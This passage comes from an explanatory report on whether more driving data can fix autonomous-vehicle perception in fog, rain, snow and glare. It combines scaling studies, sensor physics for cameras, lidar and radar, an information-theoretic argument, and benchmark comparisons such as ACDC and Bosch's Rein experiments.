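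In 2024 Huang and colleagues reported similar improvements for DriveGPT, a model that Baniodeh and colleagues describe as close to theirs in design and task. DriveGPT's scores rose with scale, and its larger versions drove well in closed-loop examples. Limited computing power restricted the search for the best balance of model size and data to a smaller range. DriveGPT also predicts motion from maps and tracked positions, so its results provide no more evidence about perception than Waymo's do.

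### Why the simulated drives disagree

Baniodeh and colleagues credit their closed-loop success to a simple design and a controlled comparison in which only scale changed. That may explain why their results differ from those of studies that compared unrelated models. It doesn't explain why they differ from the results of NVIDIA's study, because Naumann and colleagues also varied the amount of data within one simple design.

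The difference in inputs is a more likely reason. NVIDIA's network was trained on real camera images but then drove using simulated ones, which never look quite the same. The researchers altered the training images to narrow this gap, without success, but the gap may still have hurt the network's driving. Waymo's models received lists of positions and speeds, which differ little between real streets and simulators.

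Imitation also has a weakness called covariate shift. When a car drifts slightly toward the edge of its lane, it gets a view that good human drivers rarely record, so its next prediction is a little worse and it drifts further. More ordinary driving adds few examples of recovery, because competent drivers seldom need to recover. NVIDIA's test measured the distance until the car left the road, so it fully exposed this weakness. Waymo's scenes lasted only 30 seconds, giving errors less time to build up. Its software also generated 128 possible paths every tenth of a second and chose one near their consensus, which probably smoothed out many small errors.

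The two companies also scaled different things. Waymo increased the model and the data together and tested on varied scenes chosen for being interesting, while NVIDIA mainly increased the data and tested on two quiet highways. NVIDIA also tried enlarging the planning part of its network, but that didn't help. The difference in input and the drift seem to me the most likely causes, but nobody has run the experiment that would separate them.

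A smaller study shows that the gains from imitation can level off even when the input is a list of objects. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained networks on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. In simulation, collisions and road departures became less frequent up to about 20,000 scenes, or only 50 hours of driving, and then leveled off. Networks trained by reinforcement learning collided far less often with no more than 10,000 scenes. These networks also learned by driving in the simulator, which gave them practice that the recordings lacked.

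Jeon and colleagues then examined the networks' internal predictions about nearby vehicles. With more data, the networks drove better on average and learned to disregard distant vehicles, but before near-collisions they still recognized the critical vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected the mistaken predictions inside a network, its plan often shifted to a safer path. A car needs the same early recognition when something emerges from fog.

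Developers may also be able to get more from each mile. A network trained by imitation learns from each frame only through the few numbers that describe what the driver did next. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) instead has the network predict how the scene will develop, which gives it far more to learn from each frame. The paper presents this as a way to increase the benefit of added data. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) studied networks that generate driving video. A scaling law fitted to smaller networks predicted the error of a 9-billion-parameter network to within 3.6%, although that network was eight times the size of the largest in the fit. Training repeatedly on the same 5,500 hours worked as well as using fresh recordings. Both results depend on changing what the network has to learn, so neither shows that more miles alone are enough.

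### Scaling perception itself

In *STELLAR*, a large study that measures perception directly, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Waymo networks to draw three-dimensional boxes around road users from lidar, radar and camera data. They call it the first scaling study of driving perception, although Baniodeh and colleagues mention smaller experiments by Yao and colleagues the year before. The networks had between 25 million and 483 million parameters. The full dataset holds 169,000 hours of driving, some of it in bad weather, from more than ten American cities.

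Error fell as training data grew for networks of every size, but each increase in data helped less than the one before. The researchers did not find the steady decline in error seen in language models. They attribute this to labeling errors and to the repetitiveness of driving, in which even separate clips show much the same thing. More ordinary miles add more of that repetition.

Labels turned out to matter a great deal. People had labeled 600,000 of the clips, and a program labeled the rest of the roughly 50 million. The researchers tested a network with 96 million parameters on a public Waymo benchmark that scores, out of 100, how well a network finds objects and judges their heading:

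| Training before the final adjustment to the benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.8 |
| 50 million clips, mostly labeled by a program | 71.5 |
| The same, then 600,000 clips labeled by people | 75.7 |

The carefully labeled clips added almost as much as the whole automatic collection, although there were only about 1% as many. They might have added a different amount without the first stage of training, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

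The labeling program uses later frames as well as earlier ones, which could be valuable in fog. It can identify a distant pedestrian from measurements made after the car has come closer, and the network then trains on the faint early frame with the correct label. In this way, ordinary foggy miles can improve a network's perception. The method fails if no sensor ever detects the pedestrian, and the researchers also left out labels in which the program had little confidence. Both problems probably become more common as the weather gets worse.

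Enlarging the network helped with rare objects. On a set of rare and difficult cases, the network with 483 million parameters made 25% fewer errors than the one with 96 million. It also did better on strollers, animals and traffic cones. The paper gives no comparable figures for adding data. It shows a few scenes in which a network trained on the full dataset placed distant objects more accurately than one trained on a quarter of it, including objects that had returned only a few lidar points. Such sparse returns resemble what happens in bad weather, but a few chosen scenes are weak evidence that more data would help there.

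### The missing curve for bad weather

None of these studies reports how error in fog, rain, snow, dust or glare changes as training data grows. NVIDIA's data included about 400 hours on snowy or icy roads, but Naumann and colleagues treated corner cases as out of scope and did not report results by weather. Li and colleagues included bad weather in their training data but did not test performance in it separately. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes the effect of dataset size in conditions such as fog as "largely underexplored" and uses artificial fog to study it.

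The overall curves can't fill this gap. An average test score can easily hide poor results in fog, just as a fleet's overall crash rate can, so the error in fog could stop falling and the curve would barely change.

We can still use NVIDIA's formula to estimate roughly how much a shortage of foggy driving increases the error. Suppose that fog makes up 1% of the data, that a network learns about fog only from foggy driving, and that the same formula applies to fog. The 8,192 hours then include 82 hours of fog. The part of the error above the floor would be about six times as large in fog as the formula gives for all 8,192 hours, since 100^0.396 is 6.2. Collecting 8,192 hours of fog would take 100 times as much driving, or roughly 25 million miles, which Tesla's customers drive with FSD engaged in less than a day.

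The case for scale is most convincing for ordinary driving in fog. If the only problem were too little of this data, a fleet of Tesla's size should solve it quickly, and a network that also learns from clear weather would need even less fog data. The estimate does not cover a pedestrian stepping out in fog, which happens far less often. It also uses the same error floor for fog as for clear weather, which is hard to believe for detecting distant objects, because a foggy image contains less information about them.

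An engineer could measure the missing curve by testing perception on a fixed set of foggy scenes while adding ordinary driving to the training data. If error in the foggy scenes leveled off far above error in clear weather, and a larger network and better labels didn't reduce it, the likely cause would be the sensor's signal.

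## What do fog, rain, snow and glare take away from a sensor?

Fog weakens a sensor's signal steadily with distance, by an amount engineers can calculate. Glare can wipe out part of an image at any distance, and mud on a lens does the same until someone cleans it. More driving can teach a network to read a signal weakened by fog, but it can't recover the parts of an image that glare or mud has wiped out.

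### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of the light traveling from a pedestrian to a camera out of its path. They also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens, which adds a gray glow called airlight. A dark coat therefore looks paler the farther away it is, until it matches the fog behind it. Most of the airlight comes from the air close to the observer, according to *Measurement of Visibility*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

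Contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. In 1924 Koschmieder worked out how it shrinks with distance:

> C(d) = C0 × e^(−βd)

C0 is the contrast from close up, d is the distance in meters, and β measures how strongly the air weakens light. Visibility is the distance over which the air cuts a light beam to 5% of its strength. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, β is about 3 divided by the visibility.

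*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* notes that fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1 kilometer. At that point β is 0.003, and a coat 30 meters away keeps 91% of its contrast, so light fog hardly matters at short range. When visibility is 50 meters, β is 0.06 and the same coat keeps 17%. An object 50 meters away keeps 5%, and one 100 meters away keeps 0.25%, because each additional 50 meters reduces the remaining contrast to a twentieth.

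The law describes an object seen against the horizon in even daylight. A dark coat against a wet road has less contrast to begin with. At night, light from the car's headlights crosses the fog twice, on the way to the pedestrian and on the way back.

A lidar pulse always crosses the fog twice, once on the way to an object and once on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving in graded fog, models the fraction of light that remains as e^(−2βd), where β is the fog's attenuation coefficient and d is the distance to the object. With 50-meter visibility, the pulse falls to 0.25% for an object 50 meters away, while camera contrast falls that far only at 100 meters. Lidar's infrared light does not help, because a common lidar wavelength fades about 1% faster than green light under the fog formula in *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023).

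Fog scatters little of a radar's signal because its droplets, generally less than a tenth of a millimeter across, are much smaller than the radar's waves, which are about 4 millimeters long. *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), gives a formula for the remaining loss, which comes mainly from water absorbing the radio energy. The table applies all three formulas to fog near freezing with 50-meter visibility. It leaves out how much lidar and radar pulses weaken with distance even in clear air.

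| Distance to the object | Camera contrast left | Lidar pulse left | Radar pulse left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% | 99% |
| 30 m | 17% | 2.7% | 98% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 96% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 92% |

Fog droplets near a lidar also reflect its light back, and this backscatter can be stronger than the echo from a car behind them. Most lidars pass on only the two or three strongest echoes in each direction, so the car's echo may never reach the network. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often this happens. They parked cars 10 to 20 meters from a lidar, blew artificial fog in between and recorded everything the detector received. In the thickest fog, the car's echo was among the three strongest in only 34.9% of the directions that pointed at the car, and the strongest in 11.6%.

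These figures show how much the usual lidar output omits, but not how much a better method could recover. Ikeda and colleagues knew from fog-free recordings where the car's echo should be, and they counted that position even when the foggy recording had no visible peak there. In some directions, the foggy recording may therefore contain no usable signal from the car.

*Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) points out that backscatter from fog depends on droplet sizes as well as visibility. Two fogs that look equally thick to a person can therefore add different amounts of clutter to a lidar's output, and a network trained in one may do worse in the other.

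### What radar gives up

Radar's long waves give it a coarse picture. The finest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so with 4-millimeter waves, an antenna about 22 centimeters wide can resolve 1°. To match the 0.1° of a good lidar, the antenna would have to be more than 2 meters wide, which is wider than most cars.

Srivastav and Mandal give 1° as the typical resolution of newer imaging radars, both horizontally and vertically. At 50 meters, 1° covers 87 centimeters, so a standing pedestrian takes up only about two cells of the radar's picture. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) gives a camera resolution of 0.02°, which divides the same pedestrian into a few thousand pixels. The paper also describes a radar with 86 by 4 antennas that resolves 1.4° horizontally but only 18° vertically. At 50 meters, 18°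 covers 16 meters, so that radar's picture alone could not separate a stopped car from a bridge above it.

People are also weak radar targets. ITU's *Systems characteristics and compatibility of automotive radars* (2014) puts the reflecting area of a pedestrian at about 0.03 square meters, compared with 1 square meter for a car. Many surfaces act like mirrors at these wavelengths, so some echoes bounce off a wall or another vehicle and appear as objects that aren't there. Radar can't read a sign or the color of a traffic light. In fog, though, it can detect that something is 50 meters ahead and how fast it is approaching, when a camera may barely distinguish it from the gray.

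### Rain and spray

Heavy rain can hold as much water as thick fog, but it blocks far less light because the same amount of water in drops a hundred times wider has about a hundredth of the total cross-section. Raindrops are closer in size to radar wavelengths than fog droplets are, so radar loses some of its advantage in rain. By ITU's figures, rain falling at 25 millimeters an hour removes about a quarter of a radar pulse's energy on the way to a target 50 meters away and back, and 50 millimeters an hour removes about a third.

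Sources disagree about whether rain weakens lidar more than radar. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives figures for heavy rain that work out to a 55% loss for lidar over the same trip, compared with about 20% for radar. In Srivastav and Mandal's model, lidar loses less than radar. The difference may arise because drop sizes can vary at the same rainfall rate. At 50 meters the disagreement hardly matters, because even a 55% loss is small compared with the 99.75% loss in thick fog.

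In rain, false echoes are the bigger problem. Individual drops reflect enough laser light to register as points, and a network may mistake a cluster of them for an object. Radar picks up drops too, but Srivastav and Mandal say that most of these echoes are nearly stationary and so seldom look like moving traffic. Rain also leaves a thin film of water on objects, which darkens their surfaces and weakens their reflections, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), so a lidar stops detecting a wet car sooner than a dry one.

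Spray from other vehicles can be worse than the rain, because the water is finer and hangs in the car's path. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) used a sprayer to put water mist in front of a car. The lidar recorded 757 points on the front of the car in clear air and 282 to 325 through the mist, a loss of 57–63%. A truck's spray on a freeway may be thicker or thinner than this mist.

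### Snow

Falling snow combines the effects of fog and rain. Flakes hide what lies behind them and create false points in lidar data. Snowfall equivalent to 10 millimeters of water an hour can cut visibility below 100 meters. Based on the figures in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, though, radar would lose only about 13% of its pulse over 50 meters out and back. Wet snow weakens the radar signal more than dry snow does because water absorbs radio waves.

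Snow on the ground hides lane markings from cameras, lidar and ordinary car radar even after the air has cleared. A pedestrian in a dark coat may stand out better than usual against the white. The car has to get the lane positions from a map or infer them from clues such as tire tracks and the line of parked cars. A network can learn from ordinary winter driving to use tire tracks, so more miles may well help here.

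### Glare and dirt

A camera pixel can measure light only up to a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 10,000 units, and low sun reflecting off a wet road delivers 30,000 units from the asphalt and 40,000 from a painted line. The line is a third brighter than the road, but both pixels record 10,000, so the line disappears from the image. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes this loss of lane markings and the glare from sun shining straight into the lens. Oncoming headlights and reflections off snow or ice can do the same, according to *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

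No network can recover the line from those two pixels, but with a quarter of the exposure time the camera would record them as 7,500 and 10,000. The shorter exposure also quarters the light recorded from a dark coat in the shade, which may then be indistinguishable from noise, so a camera may need several exposures to capture both. How much detail glare removes therefore depends on the camera and its settings as well as on the sun. Glare affects lidar and radar much less because they supply their own signal.

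Water, mud and ice on a sensor can spoil its view even when the air is clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogs such faults, including condensation and raindrops on camera lenses, and dirt, mud and ice on lidar windows. Even radar is vulnerable, because dirt or water on its cover weakens every pulse that passes through. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that cold can also freeze a lidar or stiffen the moving parts that some models use to scan. Fixing much of this takes a wiper, heater or water jet rather than training.

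### The missing-information argument

Many engineers conclude from this physics that more training cannot solve the worst weather. Their argument has four premises:

1. A pedestrian can affect the car's estimate of the scene only through the sensor signal.
2. The network computes the estimate from that signal, using parameters that training has already set.
3. An estimate computed from a signal cannot carry more information about the scene than the signal does.
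4. In bad enough weather, the signal carries almost no information about whether a pedestrian is there.

It follows that the estimate carries almost none either, however many miles went into the training.

Premise 3 is the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about the scene it came from. Information here means mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If y is the scene, x the signal and z the estimate computed from x, then I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y). Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result that processing a signal first cannot reduce the best possible classifier's errors. Qiu (2026) gives a simpler version in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*. If two different scenes produce the same picture, no network can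 tell them apart, however many layers or parameters it has.

Software that removes haze from pictures illustrates the theorem. *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018) found that such software sometimes helped a network recognize objects, but never brought its accuracy close to what it achieved on clear pictures. The network had trained only on clear pictures, so some of the remaining errors may have come from its unfamiliarity with processed ones, which makes the evidence weaker.

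More driving changes the network in premise 2 but not the signal. The theorem is proven, so defenders of more data have to dispute premise 1 or premise 4, and they have good grounds for disputing both.

### The signal is seldom empty

A faint signal can still hold enough information to detect an object. In daytime fog with a meteorological visibility of 50 meters, a pedestrian in a black coat 100 meters away has a contrast of 0.25%. If random noise in each pixel is 1% of its brightness, his contrast is far below the noise in any one pixel. But he covers about 700 pixels in a camera that resolves 0.02°, and averaging over them cuts the noise to about 0.04%, making his contrast more than six times the noise. A network that had learned to combine the pixels could find him at twice the visibility distance.

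At 150 meters, his contrast is 0.0125%, and he covers only about 300 pixels. Averaging over those pixels still leaves noise of nearly 0.06%, so the signal is too weak to detect, though it was easy to detect 50 meters closer.

This calculation overestimates how far away a camera can detect a person, because it assumes even fog, a clean lens and a network that is given the figure's position and size in advance. Real fog is patchy, and averaging pixels doesn't remove patches the size of a person. The true limit could still be well beyond the distance at which a poorly trained network fails.

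Turgeman and Tirer provide a formula that separates a shortage of examples from a shortage of information. They study a simple classifier that tells two kinds of noisy measurement apart by comparing each new measurement with the average of its training examples. S is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, squared. With unlimited training, the error falls to the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds √S. The table applies their formula to measurements made up of 10,000 numbers, with the two kinds equally common:

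| Signal strength S | Error with 100 examples of each kind | Error with 10,000 of each | Error with unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12% | 0.18% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 49% | 46% |

In the fog example, S is about 11 for the pedestrian at 100 meters and about 0.01 for the one at 150 meters. More examples would greatly improve detection of the nearer pedestrian and do almost nothing for the farther one. A driving network is far more complicated than this classifier and could need a very different number of examples, but it faces the same two kinds of shortage. With few training examples, both pedestrians would often go undetected, and a developer looking only at the misses could not tell which ones more driving would fix.

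### Other frames and prior knowledge

A car can also use a sequence of frames, and the data processing inequality then applies to the whole sequence, which can contain much more information than any single frame. If the noise differs from frame to frame, averaging 16 frames cuts it to a quarter. In 50-meter fog, that lets a camera detect an object about 23 meters farther away. Collecting 16 frames at 36 frames a second takes less than half a second, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 6 meters.

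The frames have to be lined up before they are averaged, since the car and the pedestrian are both moving. *Joint Defogging and Demosaicking* (2016) describes combining several pictures from a moving camera to remove fog as impractical. Networks trained on video can learn to line up the frames, and ordinary driving can teach this skill. Averaging doesn't help with mud, which stays in the same place in every frame, although a pedestrian may move out from behind a small spot.

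Premise 1 also leaves out prior information, which the car has before it takes a sensor reading. A prior can come from a map or from earlier training, and it narrows the possibilities that the signal must distinguish. A network trained on thousands of roads can infer how a curb continues through a patch of fog, and it will usually be right because curbs seldom end abruptly.

A pedestrian is harder to infer in this way. Suppose someone is crossing at a certain spot in one of every 10,000 frames. If the current frames contain no information about him, the best estimate remains 1 in 10,000, and a network that always reports an empty road will be right in 9,999 of every 10,000 frames. Qiu separates what the measurement supports from what only the prior supports, and suggests changing the prior to see which parts of the picture also change. In fog, both the curb and the empty road may come from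 the prior, but only a mistake about the empty road is likely to kill someone.

### People drive with eyes alone

Defenders of cameras often point out that people drive in fog, rain and snow without lidar or radar. This shows that light alone often carries enough information for driving, which is evidence against a strong version of premise 4. It also supports Elluswamy's view that much of the difficulty is in interpreting the pictures.

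It is weaker evidence about any particular camera. Published values for the faintest contrast a person can detect range from 0.8% to 20%, according to WMO. In 50-meter fog, a black object would therefore disappear at anywhere from 27 to 81 meters, depending on the driver and the scene. *Robust Glare Detection* (2021) notes that people also adapt to glare, for example by squinting or lowering the visor. A fixed camera can change little except its exposure. People also look through a windshield with wipers, and they sit far enough behind the glass that a single raindrop hides very little.

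Careful drivers slow down or pull over in thick fog, and those who don't sometimes hit things they couldn't see. Human driving therefore doesn't show that eyesight is enough at every speed, and a driverless car that matched human drivers would have the same limit.

The argument is sound, then, for a black coat 150 meters away in 50-meter fog, a patch of road where the image is saturated, or anything behind a mud-covered lens. No amount of driving would make those signals readable with the same sensors in the same state. But the argument doesn't apply to a system that misses the same coat at 30 meters, where 17% of the contrast is left, which is more than enough for a clean camera. Between 30 and 150 meters, we can't tell from physics alone whether the network or the sensor is at fault.

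## How far does training on bad-weather data restore perception?

Engineers can find out whether the network or the sensor is at fault by training the network on bad-weather recordings and testing it in bad weather again. Only the mistakes that came from a lack of examples should become rarer. The test needs three scores, all from the same kind of network and the same sensor:

| Score | Trained in | Tested in |
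|---|---|---|
| A | clear weather | clear weather |
| B | clear weather | bad weather |
| C | bad weather | bad weather |

Suppose a network scores A in clear weather, B in bad weather, and C in bad weather after training on bad-weather data. Bad weather lowers its score by A − B. The training recovers C − B of that loss and leaves A − C. More data might recover some of the remainder, so it doesn't directly measure missing information.

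Many published robustness benchmarks take networks trained in clear weather and measure how far their scores fall in fog, rain or snow. Because they don't also test networks trained on bad-weather data, they can't show whether more data would fix the problem.

### A dataset built for the comparison

*ACDC* (2021, later extended) is a public dataset of 4,006 bad-condition images, split equally among fog, rain, snow and night. Each is paired with a picture of the same place in clear daylight. People labeled the pixels of the bad-condition images, and of some of the clear ones, as one of 19 classes, such as road, person, car or sky.

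The usual score for this task is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels assigned to that class in both the network's output and the label, divided by the number assigned to it in at least one of them. If a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900 as "person", 700 of them correctly, the score is 700 divided by 1,200, or 58%. The mIoU is the average over all classes.

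A network called HRNet got these scores after training either on Cityscapes, an older dataset of clear daytime driving, or on the bad-condition images:

| HRNet trained on | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 38.4 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 20.6 |
| Bad conditions | 74.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 65.3 |

Training on about 1,600 labeled images roughly doubled the scores in fog, rain and snow and tripled the score at night. A single camera running at 36 frames a second records that many images in 44 seconds, but they would be nearly identical and unlabeled.

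Weather explains only part of the improvement. The Cityscapes images came from a different camera on different roads, while the second network was also trained on images from the same camera and kind of streets as the test.

### One decomposition

The extended version of *ACDC* makes it possible to estimate that advantage, because it includes tests on the clear images too. These are the scores of a newer network, SegFormer:

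| Trained on | Tested on | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 800 clear images, same camera | clear images | 72.4 |
| Cityscapes | clear images | 68.4 |
| Cityscapes | bad conditions | 56.8 |
| 1,600 bad-condition images, same camera | bad conditions | 67.8 |

If A is 72.4, the loss is 15.6 points, and training on bad conditions recovers 11.0 of them (71%), leaving 4.6. But the network trained on Cityscapes loses 4.0 points even in clear weather, so weather doesn't explain that part of the loss. Setting A to 68.4 excludes those 4.0 points, and training then recovers 11.0 of 11.6 points (95%), leaving 0.6. The 95% is too high, because C still benefits from the familiar camera and A no longer does.

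A fairer estimate treats all three scores as if they came from networks trained on images from the same camera and roads. If that familiarity adds 4.0 points in bad conditions as well, B rises to 60.8, the loss is 11.6 points, and training on bad-weather data recovers 7.0 of them (60%), again leaving 4.6. This may still overstate the benefit of bad-weather data, since that network had twice as many labeled images as the clear-weather one. However, a quarter of the test images were taken at night, the hardest condition for most of the networks, so the remaining gap in fog, rain and snow may be smaller.

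For an older network, DeepLabv2, the same calculation is possible in fog for single classes:

| Class | A | B | C | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 94.1 | 66.4 | 89.9 | 85% |
| Car | 83.1 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 47% |
| Person | 56.3 | 17.6 | 35.2 | 45% |

These figures include the camera's effect, and the fog training set had only about 400 images, so more data might well recover more. Still, training on fog restored perception of the road much better than perception of people. A stronger network trained separately on each condition also recognized people worst in fog, scoring 53.5, compared with 70.8 in rain and 78.2 in snow. *ACDC* attributes this to the loss of contrast combined with the small size of distant figures. The loss of contrast fits Koschmieder's law, which describes how contrast fades with distance.

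### Better networks need less bad-weather data

Newer systems often start from a network, such as Meta's DINOv2, already trained on a huge general collection of pictures, and then learn street-scene classes from a small driving dataset. *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) reports that one such system, Rein, trained on Cityscapes alone, scored 79.5 in fog, 72.5 in rain, 70.6 in snow and 55.9 at night. Its fog score was higher than HRNet's after training on real fog, although the two tests may not have used exactly the same images.

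Much of what looked like weather damage in 2021 was therefore a weakness of the networks, which developers reduced without driving more miles. The general pictures probably included some fog and snow, so a network may still need examples of bad weather, but Rein's scores suggest that those examples need not come from driving. *The Constant Eye* (2026) reports that DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, produces nearly the same internal description of a driving scene when the scene's appearance changes, which is a likely explanation for this robustness.

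Lidar networks have had similar room for improvement. *Towards Generalized Range-View LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025) used a new method with the same clear-weather training scans, and raised one network's mIoU in real weather by 19.8 points in light fog, 15.9 in dense fog, 14.5 in rain and 18.0 in snow. *Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025), with a different method and network, raised mIoU by 14.1 points in light fog and 8.6 in dense fog. The bad-weather scans clearly held information that the original networks did not use. Both methods helped less in dense fog than in light fog, as one would expect if dense fog leaves less information in the scans.

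The cleanest published version of the three-way comparison comes from Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*. They are researchers at Bosch, the car-parts maker, and they trained Rein twice on images from the same camera, once with only the clear images and once with the bad conditions added:

| Rein trained on | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
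|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| Clear and bad-condition images | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |

The added images raised the score by about 2 points in fog, 4 in rain and at night, and nearly 6 in snow. The gain at night closed only a fifth of the 20.8-point gap to clear daylight. In fog, rain and snow, the final scores are higher than in clear weather, and in fog the score was higher even before the network had trained on any foggy images. Fog doesn't make a street easier to see, so the images must differ in something besides the weather.

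### When the bad-weather test is easier

The difference is mostly in what the images contain. Shapiro and colleagues found that the clear images had more small objects and more objects of kinds that are hard to detect. This strongly affects object detection, where a network has to draw a box around each object.

Average precision (AP) is the usual score for detection. A detector gives each box a confidence, and lowering the confidence required lets it find more of the real objects but also makes it report more false ones. AP averages the share of reported boxes that are correct across different shares of real objects found. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the box a person drew, measured as intersection over union, is at least 50%, though some tests also average over stricter limits. After training on every condition, the Bosch detector had an AP of 53.0 in fog and 32.3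 in clear weather.

Fog may have removed hard-to-detect objects from the test. If it hides a distant pedestrian from both the detector and the person drawing the boxes, the pedestrian gets no box, and the detector's score doesn't fall when it misses him. The comparison would then leave out the cases in which the sensor had lost the information, and training on bad-weather data would appear to restore more perception than it does.

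An average over classes can also hide a loss in one of them. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on the images from *ACDC*. One recent detector, YOLO11m, had an AP of 68.2 in clear weather, 68.8 in fog, 51.7 in rain, 51.6 in snow and 31.7 at night. In fog, its score for people fell from 63.9 to 57.3, but better scores for buses and trucks offset the fall. The fog images contained only 23 buses, which counted as much toward the average as all 2,134 cars. They contained 238 people, so if a detector finds half of them, the margin of error on that share is at least 6 percentage points either way.

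The effect is just as large in lidar data. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five detectors trained in clear weather on cars in heavy Michigan snow, sorting the scans by the number of points that came from falling flakes. The detectors did better when more snow was falling. Filtering out the flakes improved AP by an average of 6.7%, so they did interfere, but the upward trend remained after filtering.

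Cars returned more lidar points in heavier snow. Yang and Bos think this is because snow had built up on the cars. A layer of snow makes a car bigger and scatters light in all directions, while smooth paint can reflect a pulse that hits it at an angle away from the sensor. Nobody has yet shown whether snow has the same effect on pedestrians. It seems less likely, because people brush snow off and spend less time standing still in it.

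Comparing snowy scenes with matching clear ones helps isolate the effect of snow. Yang and Bos cite CADC+, a dataset that pairs snowy drives with clear ones, as evidence that snow creates two kinds of uncertainty in a detector, one from noise in the signal and one from a lack of training examples.

### How many examples, and in what mix?

Small amounts of bad-weather data help a lot at first. *ACDC* includes tests of DeepLabv2 with different numbers of labeled bad-condition images:

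| Labeled bad-condition images | mIoU in bad conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 (Cityscapes only) | 38.0 |
| 100 | 47.1 |
| 200 | 49.3 |
| 1,600 | 55.3 |

The first 100 images produced more than half of the total gain, some of it surely because the network was adapting to the camera. After that, each doubling of the number of images added about 2 points, with no sign of leveling off. If that pace continued, the network would need about 19,000 labeled images to match the 62.5 it scored in clear weather. Four data points are too few to show whether the pace would continue.

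*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, a 2026 study of drone detection, varied the percentage of foggy training images and also found that the largest improvement came from going from none to some. A fleet's ordinary driving already includes some fog, so the fleet has probably had this early improvement, and further miles would bring the slower gains that follow.

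The effect of the ratio of clear to bad-weather data is harder to determine. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained a lidar detector on sets of 4,000 frames and tested it in snow. Replacing half of the clear frames with real snowy ones greatly improved detection of every class, and using only snowy frames improved it further. The paper attributes the second gain to removing clear frames, which it says dilute what the network learns about snow. But the all-snow set also had 4,000 snowy frames instead of 2,000, which could explain the gain equally well.

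If the number of snowy frames is what matters, ordinary driving will eventually supply enough of them. But if clear frames dilute their effect, a fleet that adds 99 clear miles with every foggy one may gain less from the foggy mile than these experiments suggest. An experiment with 4,000 snowy and 4,000 clear frames would help show which explanation is right.

Examples of one condition can also help in another. Shapiro and colleagues added one condition at a time to the clear training images and measured AP in each:

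| Condition added | AP in fog | AP in rain | AP in snow | AP at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 39.8 | 21.8 |
| Rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 41.0 | 21.5 |
| Snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 44.5 | 21.8 |
| Night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 37.4 | 24.5 |
| All four | 53.0 | 36.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |

Perception in rain, in snow and at night improved most after training on images of the same condition, but in fog, rainy and snowy images helped more than foggy ones. The foggy images may have contained fewer useful objects. Still, training on one kind of weather can help in another, which weakens the most pessimistic version of the long-tail argument, that a network must learn every kind of weather from scratch. Training on rainy and snowy images did almost nothing for perception at night, however.

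### The cost in clear weather

Training on real bad weather has reduced these networks' performance in clear weather little or not at all. Rein's clear-weather score went from 78.6 to 78.8. HRNet's score on Cityscapes rose from 80.4 to 81.2 when its training also included the bad-condition images, while its score in bad conditions stayed at about 75.

In experiments, training on artificial fog has made detectors worse in clear weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that training a drone detector on fog reduced its performance in clear skies by 9.1%. The paper also describes an earlier experiment on driving data, in which simulated fog lowered the score of a detector that used both lidar and a camera by 42.67 points. Training on a mixture of clear and foggy data recovered 26.72 of those points (63%) but reduced performance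 in clear weather by 8.23%.

The difference may arise because the experiments with real weather added bad-weather images to a complete clear-weather dataset. In a training set of fixed size, each foggy image replaces a clear one. A fleet adds data, so it should be able to avoid most of this tradeoff.

### Labels, small datasets and artificial weather

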